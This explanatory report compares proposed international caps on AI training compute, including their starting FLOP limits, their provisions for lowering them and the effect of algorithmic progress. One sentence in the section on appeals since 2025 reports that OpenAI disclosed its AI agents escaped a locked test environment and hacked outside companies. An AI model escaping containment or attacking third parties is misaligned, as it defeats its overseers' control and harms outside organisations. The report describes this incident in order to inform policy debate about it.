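# Compute-Cap Proposals Compared: Starting Limits, Provisions for Lowering Them, and Measured Algorithmic Progress

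## What a training-compute cap limits, and why a fixed one permits more each year

A compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Since 2023, open letters, campaign groups and research institutes have proposed a worldwide cap, usually through a treaty. The aim is to stop companies and states from building AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The proposals set very different starting limits, and they also differ in what happens to the limit in later years. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so under a fixed limit the best permitted model improves every year.

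### Training compute

Each AI model at issue consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text or other data through the model, compares the model's prediction with the data, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and nearly all of the work is addition and multiplication. One addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer uses to train it. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as many.

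FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

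A training-compute cap limits the total computation used in a training run, so a run counts the same however long it takes. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month, or about one every 31 hours.

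Training compute usually means only the compute used in the final training run. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, makes this explicit in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. It thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. Unless a proposal counts experiments toward the cap, a developer can run as many small ones as its chips allow.

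### Known models on the scale

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI calculates compute from the parameter count and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run, when a company has disclosed them. Otherwise it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2.

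The largest training runs have grown recently. Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In October 2026 Internazionale published an Italian version of a New York Times piece by Aatish Bhatia. That version, *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at nearly 10^27. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces Bhatia's numbers to Epoch AI's estimates. Figures for two smaller models come from *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, explains the limits in its own draft agreement.

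| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI, 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | Internazionale |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | Internazionale |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI, 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Internazionale |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10^24 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
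| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 2026 | nearly 10^27 | Internazionale |

The Astra figure is at least the right size. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. NVIDIA's older H100 chip performs about 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take 117 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, and the chips OpenAI used are newer and faster.

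*My picture of the present in AI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, uses the same method to make an unofficial estimate of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of full speed, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations. These are low-precision operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as half-precision ones, so the choice of which type to count can double the total.

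### Why the proposals limit compute and not ability

The proposers worry about what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has trained it, and by then containing it may be impossible. A developer can calculate the compute before training, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to book tens of thousands of chips.

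Outsiders can also check compute use. Heim and Koessler note that a company renting out chips can measure how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but with given methods it cannot cut training compute without making the model less capable. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times that, so a limit in that range would not affect universities and small firms.

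A training-compute cap limits what models can do only to the extent that ability tracks compute. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters increase together. Lower error tends to go with more ability, and more ability with more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk because each of these links is loose. For example, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the arithmetic ability of OpenAI's early GPT-3 models stayed near zero and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The same article notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a large language model, so a general limit would miss a dangerous biological model of that size.

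A model's capability depends on training methods as well as compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI gave Grok 4 more initial training data than any earlier model had received, but Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

Because compute is a crude measure of risk, Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute figure should only pick out models for closer inspection. They think it should trigger light and reversible requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher figures. A low cap contradicts this advice by attaching the strictest possible requirement, a ban, to a low figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that the measure is crude but concludes that the cap should be low. It argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous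 model needs, and compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake. Both sides largely agree about what compute measures but disagree about whether it is worse to ban a harmless model or permit a dangerous one, and better measurement of compute would not settle that.

### Three kinds of limit

Proposals attach different consequences to their figures. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found three arrangements, which some documents combine:

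- **Oversight limit.** Above it a developer needs approval, a licence or monitoring, but may still train. Scholefield and colleagues' own draft treaty works this way, with national AI safety institutes able to halt a project whose risks they judge unacceptable.
- **Joint-lab limit.** Above it only a designated international laboratory may train. For everybody else this is a ban.
- **Prohibition limit.** Above it nobody may train, apart from any stated exemptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

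One proposal's oversight limit therefore should not be compared with another's prohibition limit as if they served the same purpose. A few documents give no figure. Scholefield and colleagues cite one by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that sets its thresholds at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk.

The two best-known legal compute thresholds are not caps. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training above the threshold remains lawful, and Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above it by mid-2025.

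In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates exceeded 10^26 operations in training, came out the following month.

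The main proposals for worldwide limits, in order of date, are these:

- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.
- August 2023: *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a paper by Robert Trager and others on certifying whole countries.
- October 2023: *Taking Control*, a policy paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil.
- November 2023: *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the same two authors.
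- 2024: the *PauseAI Proposal*, the demands of the campaign group PauseAI.
- 2024: *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport.
- Undated, but public by early 2025: Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*.
- Undated, and citing work from 2025: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example agreement.

### Algorithmic progress and the two formulas

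Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that reduces the training compute needed for a given ability. It may come from a better training procedure, a new model architecture or cleaner data. The annual efficiency factor, *g*, measures how fast this happens. If the same ability needs a third as much compute after one year, *g* = 3. Some researchers instead report a halving time, the number of months *m* in which the compute needed falls by half. Then *g* = 2^(12/*m*), so a halving time of nine months gives a *g* of about 2.5.

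Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen base date. It measures how much compute a developer with the base date's methods would have needed for the same result. If a cap stays fixed, the largest permitted run after *t* years has

effective compute = limit × *g*^*t*

and a regulator who wants to hold effective compute where it began has to set

limit after *t* years = starting limit / *g*^*t*

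Take a starting limit of 10^24 FLOP, as a round number, and *g* = 3, close to a published estimate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites:

| Years since the start | Effective compute under a fixed limit | Limit that holds effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

After two years, the fixed limit permits a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train at the start, roughly twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. To prevent this, the regulator would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its starting value.

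A fixed cap still greatly slows the growth of effective compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued with *g* = 3, effective compute at the frontier would grow fifteenfold a year, or 225-fold in two years, compared with ninefold in two years for a developer held at a fixed limit.

Both formulas treat *g* as constant, but a treaty could change it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement would restrict research on algorithms and let monitored runs use only methods that existed before it took effect. If that worked, *g* would fall towards 1 and a fixed limit would keep its effect. A limit on the main training run alone would not cover post-training, the further training and refinement that follow it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can add as much ability as a 5-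 to 20-fold increase in training compute.

How far the limit has to fall also depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants no model to surpass today's best must follow the second formula closely. A regulator who only wants to prevent a far more capable system may set the limit well below the level thought dangerous and let algorithmic progress use up some of the margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits, however, that nobody knows how wide that margin is.

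Lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. At a ninth of that limit, they would need 81 days. Compute is also getting cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. Together with *g* = 3, that would cut the cost of reaching a given ability about 17-fold in two years, and many more people could then afford to break the rule.

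## Starting limits in pause letters and campaign demands

Most public appeals for a halt or a slowdown contain no compute figure. The limit is instead an existing model, a level of ability, or a ceiling that others would set. The campaign group PauseAI included figures in its demand, and in 2026 two members of the US Congress wrote one of them into a bill.

### The appeals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, now more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write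 shared safety protocols.

The letter gives no compute figure and does not define "powerful". The signatories could not have given an exact figure, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. They did have compute in mind, since they quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast their training compute grew, and replied that the point had come. A laboratory could read the letter as limiting either compute or ability. Over six months the difference was small, because if *g* = 3, half a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 1.7.

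Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME the same month, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and wanted it lowered over the years. He demanded that the moratorium be "indefinite and worldwide" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*).

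Yudkowsky gave no number, but his ceiling would have started lower than the open letter's. The letter would have let laboratories keep training models as powerful as GPT-4, while Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all large training runs and the large chip clusters that carry them out. He considered one exception for systems trained only on biology and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

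Later in 2023, supporters of an international AI treaty published an open letter calling for global thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them. This letter also gave no number. "Threshold" could mean a ban or only a trigger for inspection, but a ban is the more natural reading because the letter's stated aims were to prevent an unchecked escalation of AI capabilities and to give the public access to models kept within estimated safe limits. Negotiators would still have had to settle the figure and what happens above it.

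### PauseAI's three tests

PauseAI (2024) took over the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" and defined it. The group wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Under the treaty, a general AI system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
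- its training took more than 10^25 FLOP;
- it has "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4".

Developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI accepts that this may never be possible, and says the world should then never allow the training. The tests therefore set a prohibition limit, with an exemption that no developer can currently claim. The ban does not cover narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images.

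PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP does not match the phrase it defines. It is slightly less than half the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took to train, so the rule would forbid OpenAI from repeating that training run, even though a second GPT-4 would be no more powerful than the first. GPT-4 would fit under the limit only if Epoch AI's estimate were more than twice the true figure. PauseAI gives no reason for choosing 10^25, a round number that the European Union's AI Act also uses, though not as a ban.

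The limit is too high to catch efficient models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the limit, yet the model outscores the original GPT-4 on most standard tests of reasoning. The ability test would have forbidden R1, but that test depends on a forecast, and the group does not specify who makes the forecast. A developer that wants permission has a reason to underestimate what its model will be able to do.

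PauseAI also proposes a second, much lower oversight limit. The agency would have to approve any new training run above "a certain size", for example 1 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. By a common rule of thumb, training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 20 billion word fragments of text and six operations per parameter for each fragment. That comes to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 80,000 times less than the compute test. A single NVIDIA A100 chip could do this in under five days at full speed, so the agency would have to rule on runs by students and small firms. Tracking large chip purchases would not reveal these runs.

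In May 2026 the proposal was still labelled "Version: Oct 9th, 2024", with the same tests and figures. Among the largest known training runs, Grok 4, from 2025, took about 50 times the compute limit, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly 100 times. The proposal had originally called for a pause a little below the frontier, but with its limits unchanged it came to require a return to much smaller training runs.

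### Appeals since 2025

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has drawn more than 134,000 signatures. Its one sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at most or all mental work, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. The statement contains no compute figure or reference model. Every existing model would remain lawful, as would any larger one that fell short of superintelligence. A regulator would still need a compute limit or some other measurable line to decide in advance which training runs might produce a superintelligence.

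The next large appeal did not ask for any limit. In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

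The signatories did not specify what they would pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers may build AIs above a specified capability level, which again limits capability rather than compute.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, but he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, none of which is a compute limit:

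1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes another idea from the essay, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Amodei compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles. Those treaties could set a number of missiles, but a speed limit needs an agreed way to measure progress. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out in November and suggested principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,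 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The same article quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, who thinks the waiting periods are too short and expects progress to accelerate dramatically under Amodei's rules.

A compute figure reappeared in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what it can do and proposes a permanent ban. The House bill sets a compute threshold for the less capable systems that it would only pause. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard, 2026) reports that an advanced system is generally one trained with at least 10^25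 operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the department had staff and safety rules.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill uses PauseAI's compute figure but sets a different condition for lifting the ban. PauseAI would keep the ban until somebody can guarantee safety, while the bill would lift it once a department is operating and then require developers to get federal approval to deploy their systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, but both versions of the bill were still in committee.

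### A named model compared with a number

Because the limit was defined by GPT-4, tens of thousands of people could agree on it without agreeing on a compute figure. Anyone could try the model and judge it without knowing the training details OpenAI had kept secret, and critics could not dismiss the limit as an arbitrary power of ten.

A limit on ability also keeps its strength as algorithms improve, at least in principle. If no new model may surpass GPT-4, a developer with better methods has to stop at a lower amount of compute, and nobody has to amend the rule. A fixed compute limit weakens over time, because better methods produce a more capable model with the same compute. The table again uses *g* = 3 as an illustration and counts the years from GPT-4's training.

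| Years after GPT-4 | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 | Effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP run, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 13 |

On these assumptions, a developer held to 10^25 FLOP can match GPT-4 after about eight months. From then on, PauseAI's ability test is stricter than its compute figure, which serves mainly as a quick check that inspectors can make without seeing the model. A proposal that copied only the compute figure would allow models more capable than GPT-4 within the first year.

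An ability limit is hard to enforce because nobody can measure a model's abilities in advance. PauseAI asks for oversight during training runs, which would let inspectors test a half-trained model and halt the run if they noticed a dangerous ability when it appeared. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that inspectors would notice. According to Common Dreams, they argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become.

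"More powerful" is also hard to define. A new model may write better computer code than GPT-4 but know less about medicine, and someone has to decide whether it counts as more powerful. Post-training can also make a permitted model more powerful than GPT-4 later. GPT-4 is a difficult benchmark because OpenAI has never released its parameters, so a regulator needs the company's cooperation to run new comparisons.

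A limit defined by a reference model also becomes outdated. In March 2023, nearly all the training that the letter would have forbidden had not yet happened. Anyone can now download models more capable than GPT-4, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and a ban on training such models would not remove existing copies.

### The objection from competition

Critics most often object that whoever stops first loses to whoever does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off if they all slowed down, but each one gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. Governments reason the same way. When Amodei's September essay appeared, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered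 the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

The campaigners mostly accept the premise and conclude that the limit has to cover everyone. The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a pause that included all key actors. PauseAI wants a treaty because, it concedes, countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage for long if others keep training. The same proposal nevertheless urges individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately. PauseAI thinks a worldwide ban could be enforced because a few companies control the supply of AI chips, so inspectors could track the chips and check data centres. As an incentive, the treaty letter proposed that countries that gave up the race would still have access to safe models.

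This reply is weaker if training becomes cheap. PauseAI itself expects that a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware, and tracking large clusters would not detect such a model. The group therefore also wants governments to consider limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips.

Yudkowsky rejects the premise, arguing that the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone in the United States and China alike. If he is right, no country gains by racing ahead, so there is no dilemma and all countries share an interest in stopping. Amodei thinks that safe AI is possible, so it matters a great deal to him who builds it first. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe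 that safe AI was impossible. The two men disagree about competition because they disagree about how likely a safe outcome is, and a better inspection regime would not settle that.

Amodei also objects to where the 2023 demands set the limit. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two to study current models would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answers that developers of superhuman AI will not get to learn from a failed first attempt, so the safety work has to come before the capable model, even if that takes decades.

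Neither the 2023 letter nor PauseAI's ban on training would stop researchers from examining models that already exist. The pause in the House bill might prevent some of this work, because safety researchers often fine-tune a model to see how its behaviour changes. As The Standard describes the bill, nobody could fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations until the new department had written its rules.

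## Starting limits in draft treaties and research-group agreements

Most draft treaties and research-group plans name a compute threshold, and several name two or three, with a different rule above each. Their bans begin between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Few of the drafters explain why they chose their numbers. Two who do are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose ban begins at 10^27.

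### Drafts from 2023

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and others, August 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole countries. A country would qualify by holding its companies to international safety standards and restricting trade in AI products with countries that did not qualify. Firms would need a licence to train above a compute threshold, so that data centres could turn away unlicensed firms. Scholefield and colleagues, in their 2025 review, give this oversight limit as 10^24 FLOP.

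According to the same review, Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* sets a joint-lab limit of 10^23 FLOP, above which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train, and a prohibition limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above which nobody could. The lower limit is about 20 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and one twenty-sixth of what it used for GPT-3.5. The upper limit is 250 times the lower one, just enough to repeat GPT-4's training run. Scholefield and colleagues do not report Bilge's reasons for either figure, though the upper one would fit an aim of stopping at about GPT-4's level.

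In October 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also proposed a joint lab in *Taking Control*. Only this lab, the Multinational AGI Consortium, could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs as well as people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Miotti and Wasil (2023), kept the figure of 10^24 FLOP but made it a prohibition limit. It also set an oversight limit of 10^21 FLOP. Developers training models between the two limits would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. These requirements would be a heavy burden for small models. Training GPT-2 took five times the oversight limit, and sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips at full speed would reach the limit in about 18 hours.

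Miotti explains that compute is a stand-in for a model's capabilities, but doesn't explain why the limits start at these two figures. The draft borrows some principles from Bilge's treaty, which Miotti dates to 2023.

### A ban above every existing model

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, set out a plan in "How to not build AGI," a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The plan's oversight limit only requires reporting. Developers would have to tell a regulator how much compute they used for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and how fast they run any system above 10^18 FLOP/s, which takes about 1,000 H100 chips.

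The prohibition limit is 10^27 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, applies to inference (running a finished model). A data centre running at that speed would take 116 days to perform 10^27 FLOP.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sketch how the ban might begin. The US government would ask all companies that are based in the country, do business there or use chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might end its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow, and the ban would last until countries agreed to lift it.

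Aguirre sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP because that was more than anyone had used to train a model. The largest known runs of 2025 took about half as much, so no company would have had to withdraw a product or abandon a model it had already trained. Aguirre adds that a higher or lower figure might prove right once researchers better understand how ability grows with compute. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra with nearly 10^27 FLOP.

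### Three limits below the frontier

The institute's agreement came out in November 2025. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set three limits:

- **10^22 FLOP, oversight.** A government must report any larger training run to an international technical body before it starts.
- **10^23 FLOP, prohibition on post-training.** Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further.
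- **10^24 FLOP, prohibition on training.** Nobody may use more than this to train a new model.

The report to the technical body must include the training code and an estimate of the run's FLOP, and the body's staff must have supervised access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. The technical body can demand copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Its director-general may authorise exceptions, including some runs above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

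*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same three figures and describes them as best guesses that need more study. Its oversight limit is numerically the same but milder, because the developer may go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period by giving notice. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, repeats all three figures.

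### The figures by kind of limit

The last column of the table divides each figure by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

| Proposal | Date | Kind of limit | Figure (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and others | August 2023 | Oversight (licence) | 10^24 | 1/21 |
| Bilge | 2023 | Joint-lab | 10^23 | 1/210 |
| Bilge | 2023 | Prohibition | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 times |
| *Taking Control* | October 2023 | Joint-lab | 10^24 | 1/21 |
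| Miotti | November 2023 | Oversight | 10^21 | 1/21,000 |
| Miotti | November 2023 | Prohibition | 10^24 | 1/21 |
| PauseAI | 2024 | Prohibition | 10^25 | about half |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | Oversight (reporting) | 10^25 | about half |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | Prohibition | 10^27 | 48 times |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Oversight | 10^22 | 1/2,100 |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Prohibition (post-training) | 10^23 | 1/210 |
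| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Prohibition | 10^24 | 1/21 |

The proposals use 10^24 once as a licensing threshold, once as a joint-lab limit and twice as the threshold for an outright ban, so readers can't judge how strict each proposal is from the numbers alone.

Scholefield and colleagues compare four proposals in a single sentence, listing 10^21 FLOP for Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 for Bilge, 10^24 for Trager and others, and 10^25 for PauseAI. However, 10^21 FLOP is Miotti and Wasil's oversight limit, while 10^25 is PauseAI's ban. Miotti and Wasil's ban is at 10^24, so the two bans differ by a factor of ten, not the ten thousand that the list suggests. The review mentions 10^24 in connection with Miotti and Wasil only for the joint laboratory in *Taking Control*, and it leaves out the ban in their treaty.

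The review mostly lists the lowest figure in each document, the level at which any regulation starts. A fair comparison would do the same for PauseAI and use its oversight limit of roughly 10^20 FLOP, which would make PauseAI the strictest of the four.

For a private company, no ban in the table on training a new model is lower than Bilge's 10^23 FLOP. But Bilge's relevant figure for what the world as a whole might build is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Miotti, PauseAI and the institute all set stricter limits.

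Consider a company that plans a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-3.5's training compute:

- Bilge's treaty would forbid it.
- Under Miotti's treaty the company could go ahead if it followed the required safeguards.
- Scher and colleagues would let it train if the American and Chinese inspectors both agreed.
- PauseAI would require approval from its agency.
- Trager and others would not require a licence, and Aguirre would not even require a report.

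### Whether a joint laboratory should be exempt

Supporters of a joint laboratory want to end the race between companies without ending the research. If the participating countries share the only project above the limit, none of them has to fear that another will get ahead. Bilge's laboratory would also study AI safety, including how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend (the alignment problem). Others hope that a well-funded laboratory would attract technical experts to the bodies that oversee the treaty. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, also supports a joint laboratory. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes *A Narrow Path* as a plan to send all frontier development through one international entity. Aguirre would support that plan too, but thinks it would take even more political will than a cap.

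Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption. Under the treaty they recommend, public auditors would have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and an international research institute would get no special treatment. They also doubt that joint research would do much to attract signatories, and think trade and a share in the benefits of AI are more promising.

The institute's more basic objection, made by Scher and colleagues, is that nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI systems, including regulators and international bodies. A joint laboratory would remove the pressure to hurry, but its scientists would know no more than anyone else about how to control what they built. Its model could also be stolen, which would give the thief a system that the treaty forbids anyone outside the laboratory to build.

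The institute might still accept a joint project later. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, along with a strong record of solving alignment problems over several years and good controls against misuse. Bilge would set up a joint laboratory from the start, while the institute would wait until the safety research had succeeded.

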